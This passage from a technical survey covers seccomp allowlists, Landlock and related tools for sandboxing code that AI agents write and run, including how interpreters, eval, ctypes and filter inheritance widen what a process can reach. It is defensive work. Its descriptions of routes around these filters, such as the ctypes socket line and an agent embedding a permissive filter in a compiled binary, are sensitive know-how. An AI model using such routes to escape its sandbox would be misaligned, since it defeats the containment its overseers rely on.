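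Some of those 14 lists may omit a call that the program needs, which would make the list look safer but break a feature. One is for env, which is normally used to run another program with changed environment variables. Canella and colleagues report that they checked env by hand and that it needs neither call, which is hard to reconcile with that use. Another is for Nginx, which uses execve to start its new version when an administrator upgrades it without interrupting service. B-Side also leaves execve off its list for Nginx.

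### New actions

An excess call can let code do something it otherwise couldn't. It also lets code reach the part of the kernel that handles the call, which may contain a flaw. A call can matter a great deal for one of these consequences and very little for the other. DeMarinis and colleagues distinguish the two, as do Rostamipoor, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis in *Confine*.

| Call | What it lets code do | What else may prevent it |
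|---|---|---|
| execve | Run any other program that the user may run | Landlock or file permissions |
| socket and connect | Contact other machines or local services | A separate network namespace |
| mprotect | Make memory executable, so the process can run code that wasn't in its files | Usually nothing |
| chmod | Change the permissions of any file the user owns | A read-only view of the files |
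| mount | Change which files appear where | The need for an administrator's privilege |
| unshare | Create a user namespace and hold administrator privileges inside it | System settings that forbid it |

In the log-counting example, the analysis wrongly added execve and chmod to the allowlist. Ten extra calls that read the clock or wait for a set time would have made the list longer but let the program do hardly anything new. The extra execve alone lets it run any program on the machine that the user may run, although each would run under the same filter.

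Some excess calls matter only in combination. Allowing mount unnecessarily is usually harmless by itself because, as Docker's documentation notes, the call also requires an administrator's privilege. But a process gains every privilege inside a user namespace it creates, according to the kernel's *Landlock* documentation (Salaün, 2026). An allowlist with both mount and unshare, which can create such a namespace, can therefore permit much more than a list with only one of them.

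User namespaces also expose more of the kernel. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in nf_tables, part of the kernel's network filtering, that lets an ordinary user gain root on systems where ordinary users can create user namespaces. Most desktops and many servers let them do so by default.

The source of the excess calls also matters. The analysed code never makes the calls in A \ R, so only something the analysis didn't cover can use them, such as an attacker who hijacks the program or a plugin that nobody named. The analysed code can make the calls in R \ T itself. For example, the log counter can open a socket whenever someone turns on its download option, and if an agent wrote the program, the agent also chooses the options.

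### Known kernel flaws

Researchers have estimated the second consequence, exposed kernel code, from published vulnerabilities. They identify the system calls each vulnerability involves and count the programs whose allowlists block those calls. They assume an unpatched kernel, so their results are useful mainly as a guide to vulnerabilities that nobody has found or fixed yet.

DeMarinis and colleagues checked 23 kernel flaws against 30,398 Debian programs. With sysfilter's lists in place, between 0.09% and 64.34% of the programs could still reach a flaw, depending on which one. The lowest figure is for a flaw in adjtimex, which adjusts the system clock. The highest is for two flaws, one involving clone and unshare and the other involving write. Almost every program can call write, so the 64.34% probably includes only programs that can also create a namespace.

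Thévenon and colleagues examined 36 flaws and found that B-Side's lists protected 90.33% of programs on average. The average gives each flaw equal weight, and nearly half involve calls that B-Side listed for none of the programs. Protection was much weaker for common calls, at 61.39% for a flaw tied to execve alone and 53.96% for each of three flaws tied to setsockopt, which configures a network connection.

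The stated sample is 557 programs, of which B-Side finished analyzing 441, but the percentages fit a base of 417. If the remaining 140 of the 557 programs ran without any filter, average protection would be about 68%, and protection against the three setsockopt flaws would be about 40%.

The table shows the share of programs that could still reach some of the flaws that both studies cover. For B-Side, this share is 100% minus the published protection rate.

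| Calls involved | Effect of the flaw | Reachable with sysfilter | Reachable with B-Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| clone, unshare | Memory corruption | 64.3% | 12.2% |
| socket | Privilege escalation or crash | 62.9% | 31.7% |
| setsockopt | Privilege escalation or crash | 57.1% | 46.0% |
| execve, execveat | Privilege escalation | 55.2% | 0% |
| waitid | Disclosure of kernel memory | 46.3% | 0% |
| mount | Privilege escalation | 37.5% | 27.6% |
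| keyctl | Privilege escalation or crash | 9.3% | 0% |
| ptrace | Privilege escalation | 0.4% | 16.8% |

B-Side's 0% for execve and execveat is misleading, because the same lists let about 39% of programs call execve. Thévenon and colleagues seem to count a program as protected if its list lacks even one of the two calls, although either call should be enough to reach the flaw. Correcting this row would lower the average protection by only about one percentage point, but other rows with several calls may have the same problem.

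The difference for waitid, which waits for a child process, needs another explanation because it involves only one call. B-Side may be more precise, or it may have missed some uses of the call. The samples also differ, which could explain why ptrace shows the opposite pattern. The two columns are therefore not a fair comparison of the tools, but both show the weakest protection for calls that many ordinary programs need.

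Canella and colleagues used a larger collection of 175 flaws published since 2003. Chestnut's binary version blocked about 62% of them on average, but the rate was 81.8% for the ten small busybox utilities and only 36.38% for the eight larger programs, which included git, Redis and Nginx. The larger programs are more like the ones that developers and their agents run.

These results also show that a few calls can greatly change the share of flaws a list blocks. Chestnut's two versions allowed git 82 and 85 calls, yet the 85-call list blocked 58.3% of the flaws and the 82-call list blocked 34.3%. For SQLite, the compiler version's 92-call list blocked 62.9% and the binary version's 102-call list blocked 32.6%.

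These figures all compare a derived list with no filter. A sandbox that already has a general filter gains less. For example, Docker's default profile refuses mount, keyctl and bpf, so a derived list adds little protection against flaws in those calls. Rostamipoor and colleagues measured the gain for 27 popular containers. Docker's profile already blocked 25 of the flaws in their collection, and the derived filters blocked another 20 across the containers.

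### Flaws from 2026

UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists nine vulnerabilities, all with public attack code and patches. It marks two as actively exploited, and programs can reach both through commonly used system calls.

One of the two flaws lets an unprivileged program change what other processes see when they read a file, which can give the program root access. To reach the flaw, a program must create an AF_ALG socket, which gives access to the kernel's cryptographic functions. Docker (2026) reports that its default profile allowed these sockets. Schneier writes in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* that the default seccomp profile in Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, didn't block the call that creates them either.

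An allowlist without socket would have blocked this flaw, but sysfilter's lists permit socket for about 63% of Debian programs. To block it in those programs, a filter must also check the type of socket requested. When the network is off, Codex's filter permits only Unix domain sockets, so it would have refused an AF_ALG socket. The log counter's download option needs socket, so even a perfectly precise list would permit the call, and a filter that checked only call numbers would have left the flaw exposed.

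Three other entries in the tracker involve rxrpc or rds, two network protocols with their own kinds of socket. Few programs need either, so a filter could permit the socket call for ordinary connections and still refuse it for these protocols.

The other actively exploited flaw is in epoll, a family of calls for waiting for activity on many files or connections at once. SecurityWeek's *Proof-of-Concept Exploit Released for Linux ‘Bad Epoll’ Root Access Vulnerability* reports that the flaw could give an unprivileged process root on desktops, servers and Android phones. According to Hive Pro's *Bad Epoll* (2026), code can reach it even from inside Chrome's sandbox for web pages, and only a patch removes it.

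A derived list can't protect a program from epoll flaws if the program needs epoll, as most servers do. In the tests by Rostamipoor and colleagues, filters blocked two older epoll flaws in only 1 of the 27 containers. The log counter doesn't need epoll, so a precise list would protect it. A general blocklist is unlikely to block epoll because so many programs depend on it.

The epoll flaw also shows the limits of ranking calls by danger. One can fairly easily judge what new actions a call permits, but nobody knows in advance which kernel code contains the next flaw. Even clock calls have had serious flaws. The adjtimex flaw disclosed kernel memory, and Rostamipoor and colleagues list a flaw in clock_nanosleep, which pauses a program, that could crash the machine or give a user extra privileges. Ten surplus clock calls permit almost no new actions but still expose more kernel code.

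Filters matter most after such a flaw is published and before it is patched. Docker writes that attack code for the AF_ALG flaw was public before many Linux distributions had a fix, so for several days updating Docker was one of the few protections available to users who couldn't build their own kernel.

### Calls that do the same job

Linux often has several calls for one job, usually because developers added a more flexible version and kept the old one for existing programs. Canella and colleagues list 15 groups of these near-equivalents, including the following:

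| Job | Calls |
|---|---|
| Start a program | execve, execveat |
| Open a file | open, openat |
| Accept a network connection | accept, accept4 |
| Send data through a socket | sendto, sendmsg, sendmmsg |
| Receive data through a socket | recvfrom, recvmsg, recvmmsg |

Blocking one call gains little if the program can use another from the same group. Thévenon and colleagues report that B-Side excluded execveat from the allowlists of all six applications in their main test, but excluded execve for only Nginx and memcached. The other four applications could still start any program, so excluding execveat shortened their allowlists without limiting what they could do.

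If a program already needs `openat`, also allowing `open` gives it no important new ability and exposes little more kernel code, because the two calls run mostly the same code. Counting groups of equivalent calls would therefore measure privilege better than counting individual calls.

To account for these alternatives, Canella and colleagues expanded their 175 flaws into 231 combinations of calls that could trigger them, and then into 320 by substituting equivalent calls. They left mmap out of this part of their evaluation, so the combinations don't cover every alternative. Chestnut's compiler version blocks mprotect in 11 of the 18 programs, but a process may still be able to request new executable memory with mmap, which nearly every program needs.

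### Checking argument values

A filter can allow a system call for some purposes and block it for others if a register value distinguishes them, as it does for the kind of socket a program requests.

Rostamipoor and colleagues extended Confine, the container tool, to find automatically which argument values a program uses. At each place where a program makes a call, the tool looks for constants that reach the argument registers. If it finds an argument's value at every such place, the filter permits only those values. The tool restricted 421 arguments across the 27 containers.

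Checking argument values blocked many more known flaws than removing more calls did. Of 42 flaws, filters that checked only call numbers blocked about 7 per container, while filters that also checked argument values blocked about 22. Filters could block the flaws tied to setsockopt, socket and ioctl (a call that sends commands to devices) only by checking arguments. The researchers chose flaws for which they could identify the necessary calls and values, so the gain might be smaller for a different set.

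The gain also depends on the program. For the monitoring tool Telegraf, the number of blocked flaws rose from 6 to 32, but for Perl it rose by only 5. Perl's interpreter passes on values from the script, so they don't appear as constants in the interpreter's own code.

Argument checks fail when the value to be checked is in memory. In response to the AF_ALG flaw, Docker first changed its profile to refuse socket calls whose first argument is AF_ALG. But 32-bit programs can also create sockets with socketcall, which receives only the address of the memory that holds the real arguments. A filter can't read that memory, so Docker blocked socketcall altogether.

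Blocking socketcall broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some games and older software. Docker then permitted socketcall again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux access control systems. Both systems check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever system call the program used. On a machine with neither system active, the route through socketcall stays open until someone patches the kernel.

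A filter that blocks all 32-bit calls, as sysfilter's does, avoids this problem. Docker couldn't block them all without breaking the 32-bit programs its users run.

### The file name a filter cannot read

The same limit applies to opening files, which almost every program does. Suppose the log counter opens a file called app.log. It puts these values in the registers before it calls openat:

| Register | Content | What the filter can tell |
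|---|---|---|
| %rdi | A number that stands for the current directory | Where the kernel will start looking for a relative path |
| %rsi | The memory address of the text "app.log" | Only the address |
| %rdx | Flags for reading or writing | Whether the program wants to read or write |

If the program put the address of a private key's file name in %rsi instead, the filter would receive only another address. Permitting openat therefore lets the program open any file that the user can open. The filter could allow only read-only flags, which would stop the program from using openat to change files but still let it read the key.

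Better static analysis can't solve this, because even a list of exactly the four calls that the log-counting task needs would let the program read the user's private files and print them. Without a check on the flags, the program could also overwrite files. Canella and colleagues acknowledge that Chestnut can't stop an attacker from changing configuration files if the program needs the calls for file access and the file permissions allow it.

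The sandbox can avoid the problem by opening app.log itself and passing the open file to the program. Openat can then be removed from the list, leaving only read, write and exit_group. This suits a small program whose inputs are known in advance. It is harder for a program that loads shared libraries, because the loader also opens files, so the filter would have to start after loading.

### What Landlock adds

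Landlock can check the file itself, because it makes its decision inside the kernel after the kernel has found the file that the path leads to. A launcher could restrict the log counter in four steps, following the procedure that Salaün describes:

1. It creates a set of rules and names the actions to control, such as reading, writing, creating and executing files. Landlock will refuse these actions wherever no rule allows them.
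2. It opens app.log and adds a rule that allows reading it. If the program uses shared libraries, the launcher adds a similar rule for the directories that hold them, such as /usr.
3. It gives up the ability to gain new privileges.
4. It applies the rules to itself and starts the log counter, which inherits them.

As with seccomp, a process can add restrictions later but can't remove any. The two mechanisms cover different requests. In this table, the allowlist contains exactly the four calls the task needs, and the launcher installs it after start-up.

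| What the program tries | Allowlist only | Allowlist and Landlock |
|---|---|---|
| Read app.log | Permitted | Permitted |
| Read a private key in the user's home directory | Permitted | Refused |
| Overwrite the user's shell settings | Permitted | Refused |
| Open a network socket | Refused | Refused |
| Reach a flaw in the kernel code that looks up file names | Possible | Possible |

The last row is the same in both columns because the kernel has to look up the file before Landlock can decide whether to allow access. For files, Landlock mainly limits what a program can do, while the allowlist also limits how much kernel code the program can reach. The version that Salaün documents in October 2026 can also limit some of the kernel code a program can reach, because it adds rules for privileges and namespaces. A launcher can use these rules to stop a process from creating a user namespace,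 even with clone3, whose flags a seccomp filter can't check.

Landlock checks permission to read or write when a program opens a file, so a file already open when the rules take effect stays usable, as Salaün explains. Its network rules specify ports but not machines, so a rule that permits connections to port 443 permits them to any server on that port. Older kernels support fewer kinds of rule. The documentation recommends that programs drop whatever the kernel doesn't support and apply the rest, so the same launcher may give weaker protection on an older kernel.

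Landlock also doesn't block every surplus call in the log-counting example. It can block the unneeded execve if no rule allows the program to execute files, but none of the file rights in Salaün's documentation covers chmod. If the allowlist contains chmod by mistake, the log counter can still make the user's private key readable by every account on the machine, even though Landlock stops it from reading the key.

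## Scripts and interpreters

Agents often write Python, JavaScript or shell code, which the processor can't run directly, so an interpreter reads the script and carries out its instructions. When someone types `python3 sum.py`, the compiled program that starts is python3, and sum.py is a file it reads. Both sysfilter and B-Side analyze only the compiled program, so they produce the same allowlist for every script that python3 runs.

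sysfilter's developers designed and tested it for C and C++ programs. Thévenon and colleagues built B-Side for compiled programs because a cloud provider or desktop sandbox can't count on having the source code. With a script, the sandbox always has the source code, but these tools can't use it.

The pruning that shortens other programs' lists also fails on interpreters. An interpreter typically finds its built-in functions in tables that pair each function's name with a pointer. The code that reads these tables runs for almost any script, so an analysis that allows for every input has to keep every function in them. It is as if main in the eleven-function example used the array fp_arr, so that no tool could safely remove f6, f7 or f8.

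Even a perfect analysis of the interpreter would give a long list, because the list must cover every script the interpreter could run. If R(s) is the set of calls that the interpreter can make while running a script s, the list is the union of R(s) over all possible scripts. For one short script, most of these calls may fall in R \ T, the excess that better analysis can't remove.

In *Santa*, Pancholi, Kellas and colleagues (2026) ran sysfilter and another static tool, SysPart, on the small services that make up several demonstration web applications. SysPart separates the calls a server makes during initialization from those it makes later. The table lists six of the services, with the languages used in the applications' public source code.

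| Service | Language | SysPart | sysfilter | Recorded while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| productpage | Python | 157 | 173 | 55 |
| recommendation | Python | 157 | 173 | 55 |
| email | Python | 157 | 173 | 56 |
| ratings | JavaScript (Node.js) | 137 | 137 | 39 |
| currency | JavaScript (Node.js) | 137 | 137 | 53 |
| payment | JavaScript (Node.js) | 137 | 137 | 53 |

The three Python services do different jobs, but each tool gave all three a list of the same length. Each tool's three lists are very likely identical, though equal lengths don't prove it. For the compiled services in the same study, the two tools listed between 68 and 88 calls.

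### Summing a column

Suppose an agent writes this script to add up the third column of a file:

```python
total = 0
for line in open("sales.csv"):
    total += float(line.split(",")[2])
print(total)
```

The table below compares the kinds of system call that the script needs with those that Python and its standard library can make. The script is invented, and the table is illustrative, not measured.

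| Kind of call | Needed for the sum? | How another script could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Open and read files | Yes | `open` |
| Write output | Yes | `print` |
| Get memory | Yes | Almost any statement |
| Delete or rename files | No | `os.remove`, `os.rename` |
| Change file permissions | No | `os.chmod` |
| Use the network | No | The `socket` module |
| Start other programs | No | The `subprocess` module |
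| Stop other processes | No | `os.kill` |
| Create a user namespace | No | `os.unshare`, in recent versions |

Python also makes its own system calls before it runs the first line of the script. It loads shared libraries, searches directories for its modules, sets up signal handling and gets random bytes. People find these set-up calls hard to list by hand. In *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a study of how developers use seccomp, participants wrote filters for a simple watchdog script. Every session ended with a different set of calls, and two participants forgot exit_group.

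One easy improvement would be to analyze the interpreter together with only the modules that the script imports. Many Python modules are shared libraries that the interpreter loads on demand, and sysfilter and B-Side already let the user name such files. In the column-sum example, this might remove the network calls if the socket module is a separate file in that build of Python. It wouldn't remove execve or chmod, because Python uses `os` during start-up and the functions behind it are part of the interpreter.

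### Saphire: a table of built-in functions

A script usually reaches the kernel through the interpreter's built-in functions. Bulekov, Jahanshahi and Egele (2021), in *Saphire*, used this to derive a separate list for each script in PHP, a language for building websites. Maquelin (2022), in *System Call Argument Filtering for Interpreted Languages*, describes how Saphire works:

1. It builds a call graph of the PHP interpreter and its libraries, and records which system calls each built-in function can reach. The graph misses calls through pointers, so Saphire also runs the interpreter's test suite and records which system calls occur during which PHP function.
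2. It parses each script, lists the built-in functions that the script uses, and looks up their system calls in the table from step 1.
3. When PHP is about to run a script, an extension to the interpreter installs a seccomp filter with that script's list.

Step 1 takes about an hour, mostly for the test suite, but users only have to repeat it when the interpreter changes. This would suit an agent that writes many short scripts, since each new script needs only the other two steps.

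Bulekov and colleagues tested Saphire on 21 web applications and plugins with known vulnerabilities. It stopped the attacks, blocked no legitimate requests in the tests, and slowed real applications by less than 2%.

Lei and Shue, in *Making (Only) the Right Calls*, give figures that show how much the second step can save. They compared the lists that four tools produce for the whole PHP engine:

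| Tool | Calls listed |
|---|---|
| Confine | 194 |
| sysfilter | 159 |
| Saphire | 123 |
| Lei and Shue's tool | 119 |

The last two lists are shorter partly because their filters start only when PHP begins handling a request, so they can leave out calls needed only at start-up. Both tools also rely on test runs to find the targets of pointer calls, so they may have missed some targets that sysfilter's more cautious rule includes.

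When Lei and Shue's tool also analyzed WordPress's scripts, the average list fell from 119 calls to 32. Nearly three quarters of the calls that PHP scripts in general might make were therefore unnecessary for a typical WordPress script. With these lists, the tool blocked no legitimate requests in tests that ran 54% of WordPress's code.

The table of built-in functions does not account for the arguments that a script passes, so it can allow system calls the script never needs. PHP's fopen, for example, can open both files and web addresses. A PHP version of the column sum would use it only to open sales.csv, but a table that covers everything fopen can do would add socket and connect to the allowlist.

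Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *HODOR*, also say that Saphire's analysis of the C library can't detect that the function for creating threads uses `clone`, or that `system`, which runs a shell command, uses `execve`. Saphire's test runs may fill these gaps, but only for functions that the tests exercise.

Lei and Shue also tested Saphire against attacks on ten published vulnerabilities. It stopped the five attacks that started a new process, but none of the five that used only calls already on the script's list. Bulekov and colleagues' better result therefore depends partly on which attacks they chose. Lei and Shue's tool stopped all ten by changing the list as PHP moves between files and functions, so that code can use a call only where the application normally makes it. This requires a custom kernel module, because seccomp can't detect which part of a script is running and can't relax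 a filter once installed.

The same limitation makes Saphire awkward on a busy web server. A PHP process that has installed one script's filter can't switch to another's, so the server must restart the process or keep a separate group of processes for each script. An agent's script usually runs in a new process that ends when the script does, which avoids this problem.

### HODOR: two lists for Node.js

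HODOR, by Wang and colleagues, derives system call lists for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. A call to a built-in function passes through several layers before it reaches the kernel. If a script uses `exec` to run a command, Node.js's own JavaScript code calls a C++ function, which calls the libuv library, which calls the C library, which makes the execve system call. HODOR builds a call graph for each layer and joins the graphs into one table.

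The HODOR paper reports the same kind of excess in Node.js that fopen causes in PHP. libuv sends many file operations through one function, which chooses the operation based on a number passed by the caller. In an ordinary call graph, a script that only checks a file's permissions therefore appears able to write to it too. HODOR makes a separate copy of the function for each operation and deletes the branches that don't apply. With this and a similar change for function pointers, HODOR's allowlists were 71% as long as those from the call graph tool it builds on.

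Node.js does some work on its main thread and passes other tasks, such as reading files in the background, to a pool of helper threads. Seccomp filters can apply to individual threads, so HODOR gives the main thread and the pool separate allowlists.

Wang and colleagues tested HODOR on 168 Node.js packages with known vulnerabilities, and it permitted an average of 66 out of 335 system calls. For 39 packages that used none of Node.js's built-in modules, it permitted only the 28 calls that the engine makes on its main thread. A JavaScript program that only does calculations could have a similarly short list. The researchers found those 28 calls by tracing Node.js with no application running, so they might have missed a call that the engine rarely makes.

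The evidence that HODOR's filters don't break programs is weaker than it looks. All 168 packages passed their tests, but HODOR had already used test suites for those packages to complete its call graphs, so it could already have recorded any call the tests needed. The tests ran about 70% of the lines in the packages themselves, and 34% counting their dependencies. HODOR also passed tests on three popular web tools, but those tests covered only 11% of the code on average, including dependencies.

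A 169th package crashed. It ran Python scripts, which HODOR doesn't analyze, so the list lacked calls that Python needed.

For Python, the open-source tool secimport gives each imported module its own system call allowlist. It builds these lists by recording the calls each module makes while the program runs, so a list can omit calls that those runs didn't trigger.

### Restricting arguments as well

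In a thesis, Maquelin extended Saphire to restrict the values that scripts can pass to system calls, and compared two methods on the web applications phpMyAdmin, Drupal and Joomla.

One method that used symbolic execution on the PHP interpreter found restrictions for only 3% to 4% of the arguments to the system calls used by three applications, and the resulting filters stopped all three from loading their login pages. This is partly because argument values often come from the script, a problem that also limited Confine's argument checks for Perl.

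The other method recorded argument values while the interpreter's test suite ran. It restricted about 40% of the arguments, and the applications passed their tests. Maquelin had to leave out sizes and offsets, which vary with the data, because filters that included them blocked the login pages. The method also leaves out pointers, so it can't restrict which files a script opens.

Maquelin suggests linking each argument of a built-in function to the system call arguments that depend on it, but doesn't test the idea in the thesis. With these links, a tool could use a constant in the script to work out what the kernel will receive. This might also solve the fopen problem, since the column-sum script names an ordinary file.

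### What a script can hide

Script analysis works only if the tool can determine which functions the script calls, and several features of scripting languages can prevent this. For each feature, the table gives the assumption a tool would have to make to be sure of not missing any calls.

| Feature | Example | Cautious assumption | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text as code | `eval(text)` | The text could use any function | Every call that any script could make |
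| Function names chosen at run time | `getattr(os, name)()` | The name could be any function in the module | Every call the module can make |
| Imports chosen at run time | `importlib.import_module(name)` | The script could load any installed module | The calls of every installed module |
| Native extension modules | `import numpy` | The script could use anything in the module's compiled code | Every call that code can reach |
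| Foreign function interfaces | `ctypes` | The script could call any C function | Possibly every system call |
| Just-in-time compilation | JavaScript in Node.js | The engine will create new machine code as it runs | Calls that make memory executable |

The cautious assumption about eval cancels most of the benefit of analyzing the script. If a typical WordPress script contained one eval that the tool couldn't resolve, its allowlist would have to grow from 32 system calls back to 119.

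The tools avoid this by making less cautious assumptions. HODOR runs test suites and adds whatever the evaluated text did during them. Lei and Shue's tool traces each variable back to where the script set it, logs the remaining names at run time, and reports any it still can't resolve. Lei and Shue say this resolved every call in the applications they tested. They also suggest blocking all system calls while eval runs, which would stop attacks that inject code there but would break a script that reads a file inside eval.

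These choices keep the lists short, but they may leave out calls that a script needs. On seven JavaScript packages, HODOR's static analysis found 92% of the links between functions that the researchers observed at run time, while two earlier tools found 80% and 52%. According to its abstract, *Minimalist*, a tool that removes unused code from PHP applications, cannot guarantee a complete call graph either, because of PHP's dynamic features.

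An import whose name comes from outside the script is especially hard to bound on an agent's machine. If the agent can install packages, the set of modules the script could load may change after the analysis.

Native extension modules are compiled libraries that a script can import like any other module. Agents often use them for data work. If the column-sum script used pandas, a popular package for tables of data, it would load a large amount of compiled code to do the same addition. Script analysis doesn't cover this compiled code. The binary methods from earlier sections can analyze it, but function pointers make them allow some unneeded system calls, as with other binaries. HODOR doesn't yet analyze native extensions, and none of its test packages used any. Abbadini (2024), in *Sandboxing and Data Protection in Cloud Computing Environments*, warns that a bug in such a library can compromise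 a system even if the script's language and the interpreter are safe.

A foreign function interface lets a script call functions in C libraries directly. Python's is ctypes, and this line uses it to open a network socket without importing the socket module:

```python
ctypes.CDLL(None).syscall(41, 2, 1, 0)
```

A tool that handles ctypes could read the constant 41 and add only socket to the list. If the script calculated the system call number or read it from a file, the tool would have to permit every system call or omit the one the script makes.

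Just-in-time compilers turn frequently used parts of a script into machine code while it runs. Static analysis of the interpreter can't examine this code because it doesn't exist until the script runs. The compiled code normally calls the interpreter's existing functions to make system calls, so it adds few entries to the allowlist. But the filter must let the process make memory executable, which also helps an attacker run new machine code.

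Interpreters without a full just-in-time compiler may need executable memory too. Maquelin found that almost 70% of phpMyAdmin's files required it under PHP 7.1, which can't compile whole scripts to machine code. The cause may be PHP's regular expression library, which can compile search patterns to machine code.

A hostile author could exploit the cautious assumptions by adding one eval to get every call the interpreter can make. For untrusted scripts, as for untrusted compiled code, it is safer to leave anything the tool can't resolve off the allowlist.

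### Compiling the agent's code instead

The binary methods apply directly if the agent writes the column sum in C, Go or Rust. The compiled program contains the instructions for this task and the library code it uses, but no interpreter. It need not include the functions behind `os.chmod` unless a library uses them, and a tool can follow the program's calls without a separate table for built-in functions.

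Neither SysPart nor sysfilter produced an allowlist for any of the Go services that Pancholi and colleagues tested. B-Side may be more suitable for Go programs because it can handle Go's system call wrappers.

Go programs also include a runtime, which makes system calls to manage memory and threads. A program that sums a column would therefore need more system calls in Go than in minimal C. But memory errors in a C program can let a malicious input file take control of it. Go and Rust prevent most such errors.

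Some compiled languages have the same problem as scripts. Java and C# programs usually consist of bytecode, instructions that a virtual machine interprets or compiles as the program runs. An analysis of the virtual machine alone, like an analysis of python3, covers everything any program could make it do. SysPart and sysfilter produced no lists for the Java services either.

Packaging a Python script as a single executable file doesn't help, because the file normally contains the interpreter and the script's bytecode. A binary analysis would still find the interpreter's calls.

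## Programs that start other programs, and phases of execution

The allowlists described so far each cover one program, but an agent's commands often start several. For example, `make test` can run a shell, a compiler, a linker and then the program under test. A child process inherits its parent's filter and can't relax it, so the parent's allowlist must also include every system call that any of its descendants needs.

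### One list for two programs

DeMarinis and colleagues illustrate the problem with two programs, P1 and P2. P1 can start P2 through execve.

| Program | Calls it needs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | read, write, rt_sigreturn, execve | 4 |
| P2 | read, write, open, close, lseek, mmap, munmap, clone, wait4, getcwd, gettimeofday, getuid, getgroups, futex, dup3, seccomp | 16 |

They again label call 15 as exit instead of rt_sigreturn. With the right label, neither list contains an exit call, so real programs would need slightly longer lists, but this doesn't change the argument.

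Suppose P1 runs under its own four-call list. P2 inherits that list and can't open a file or get memory, so it fails almost immediately. It also can't install its own filter, because P1's list lacks the calls needed to install one.

sysfilter offers two ways around this. In union mode, both programs get the combined list. They share read and write, so the union has 4 + 16 − 2 = 18 calls. Both programs now work, but P1 has 14 calls that it doesn't need, and P2 has two, rt_sigreturn and execve.

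In hierarchical mode, P1 still gets all 18 calls, but a second filter cuts P2's list to its own 16. DeMarinis and colleagues write that this happens right before P1 starts P2. That can't be literally true, because P1 couldn't start P2 under the shorter list, which lacks execve. The second filter could take effect while P2 is loading, which is when sysfilter normally installs its filters. Sysfilter adds a small library to each program, and the loader runs the library's installation function.

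Hierarchical mode therefore removes P2's two surplus calls but none of P1's 14. If A(p) is the list that program p needs for itself, and p can start the programs c₁, c₂ and so on, its filter must permit

F(p) = A(p) ∪ F(c₁) ∪ F(c₂) ∪ …

A program that starts no other programs gets only its own allowlist, and the top-level program gets the union of all the allowlists. If two programs can start each other, as a shell and `make` can, both get the same allowlist.

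An advantage of inheritance is that if an attacker takes over P1, writes a new executable and runs it, the new program is still limited to P1's 18 calls.

### A shell, git and a compiler

The table applies this rule to an invented agent session.

| Program | What it may start | Its list in hierarchical mode |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Any command the agent types | The union of all the lists below |
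| git | A pager, an editor, ssh, hook scripts | Its own calls and theirs |
| Package manager | Build and installation scripts | Its own calls and those of any script in a package |
| Compiler | An assembler and a linker | Its own calls and theirs |
| Test runner | Code that the agent has just written | Its own calls and whatever that code needs |
| cat | Nothing | Its own calls |

The shell needs execve, and the package manager needs socket, connect and chmod. Because programs started by the shell inherit its list, that list must contain all four calls. Any program without a filter of its own can then make all four. Without its own filter, the log counter from earlier sections could use the network and change file permissions, even if a perfect analysis had shown that it needs to do neither.

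Measurements by DeMarinis and colleagues indicate how quickly a combined allowlist grows. sysfilter listed a median of 90 calls for a single Debian program. It listed 148 for 100 GNU core utilities combined, most of them simple commands like cat and ls, and 163 for three Vim programs combined. A session that also runs Python would need a still longer list, because sysfilter listed 173 calls for each of the Python services in the previous section.

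A tool that trims the list at each program start must also know which programs can start which others. sysfilter could determine only about 30% of the execve arguments in the Debian programs. For the rest, a user has to supply a "recipe" that lists the relationships. In a shell, the program's name comes from the command someone types, so no analysis of the shell can find it. DeMarinis and colleagues say that sysfilter isn't suited to command interpreters or other programs that run arbitrary scripts. Their tests left out cases that start arbitrary external programs, so there is little evidence on how well either mode works in practice. Hierarchical mode wouldn't work unchanged inside OpenShell, which blocks the seccomp call that sysfilter uses to install its filters.

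Canella and colleagues ran into the inheritance problem when they applied Chestnut to git. `git diff` and `git log` failed because they made calls that their parent's filter blocked. Both commands normally show their output through a pager, a separate program that the user can configure. The researchers traced the commands and added the missing calls to the list, which fixed both. But a list repaired this way is based on the programs that ran during the trace, so a user who switches to another pager, or an agent that turns the pager off, may need a different list.

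### One policy for a container

A container holds a program with the libraries and utilities it needs, and Docker normally applies one filter to everything inside. The container may run many other programs before the main one starts. The MongoDB container, for example, first runs bash, chown, find, id and numactl.

Confine builds one allowlist for the whole container. It starts the container, records every program that runs in the first 30 seconds, analyzes each of them statically and combines the results. Rostamipoor and colleagues did this because including every program in the container image would have blocked fewer than 80 of 335 system calls. When it included only the observed programs, Confine blocked at least 144 in about half of the 27 containers.

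Confine then adds a second filter for the main program. It replaces that program with a small launcher, which installs the stricter filter and then starts the real program. On average, this increased the number of blocked calls by 25%. The gain was largest for containers that run many utilities during set-up:

| Container | Calls permitted during set-up | Calls permitted for the main program |
|---|---|---|
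| PostgreSQL | 221 | 149 |
| Nginx | 176 | 131 |
| Apache | 159 | 132 |
| Julia | 171 | 164 |

The second filter has to permit execve because the launcher uses it to start the main program. The main program needs execve anyway in all but three of the 27 containers. Rostamipoor and colleagues found that the second filter blocked only slightly more known kernel flaws than the container-wide filter did.

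Confine works best when a container ends up running one long-lived program. The researchers excluded images that start only a shell or nothing at all, and 11 popular images that keep several applications running. An agent's container resembles the excluded ones. It is hard to predict from the first 30 seconds which commands the agent will run an hour later, so the cautious choice is to include every program in the image. In the images that Rostamipoor and colleagues studied, that would permit more than 255 of 335 calls, not far from the roughly 300 that ai-jail permits without any analysis. An agent that can install packages may also add programs that the analysis never covered.

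### Changing the filter at each program start

SysXCHG avoids the union by changing a program's filter each time execve runs, according to *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026). P1 could then be allowed only its own four calls, and P2 only its own 16.

This requires extensive changes to how Linux passes seccomp filters from one program to the next. The standard kernel doesn't include these changes, so somebody has to reapply and test them after every kernel update. Rossi and colleagues note that another research group proposed more flexible, programmable filters for Linux, but the kernel community didn't accept the patch.

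SysXCHG also stores each filter in the program's executable file, which is convenient for software that an administrator installs. But an agent that can compile programs can write executable files, and it could put a very permissive filter in one unless some other rule limits what the kernel accepts. Scripts would gain less from SysXCHG because all scripts run by the same interpreter would share its list.

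Giving up strict inheritance creates a risk even for trusted programs. An attacker who controls P1 could start P2 and try to use its arguments or input files to make it issue calls that P1 can't.

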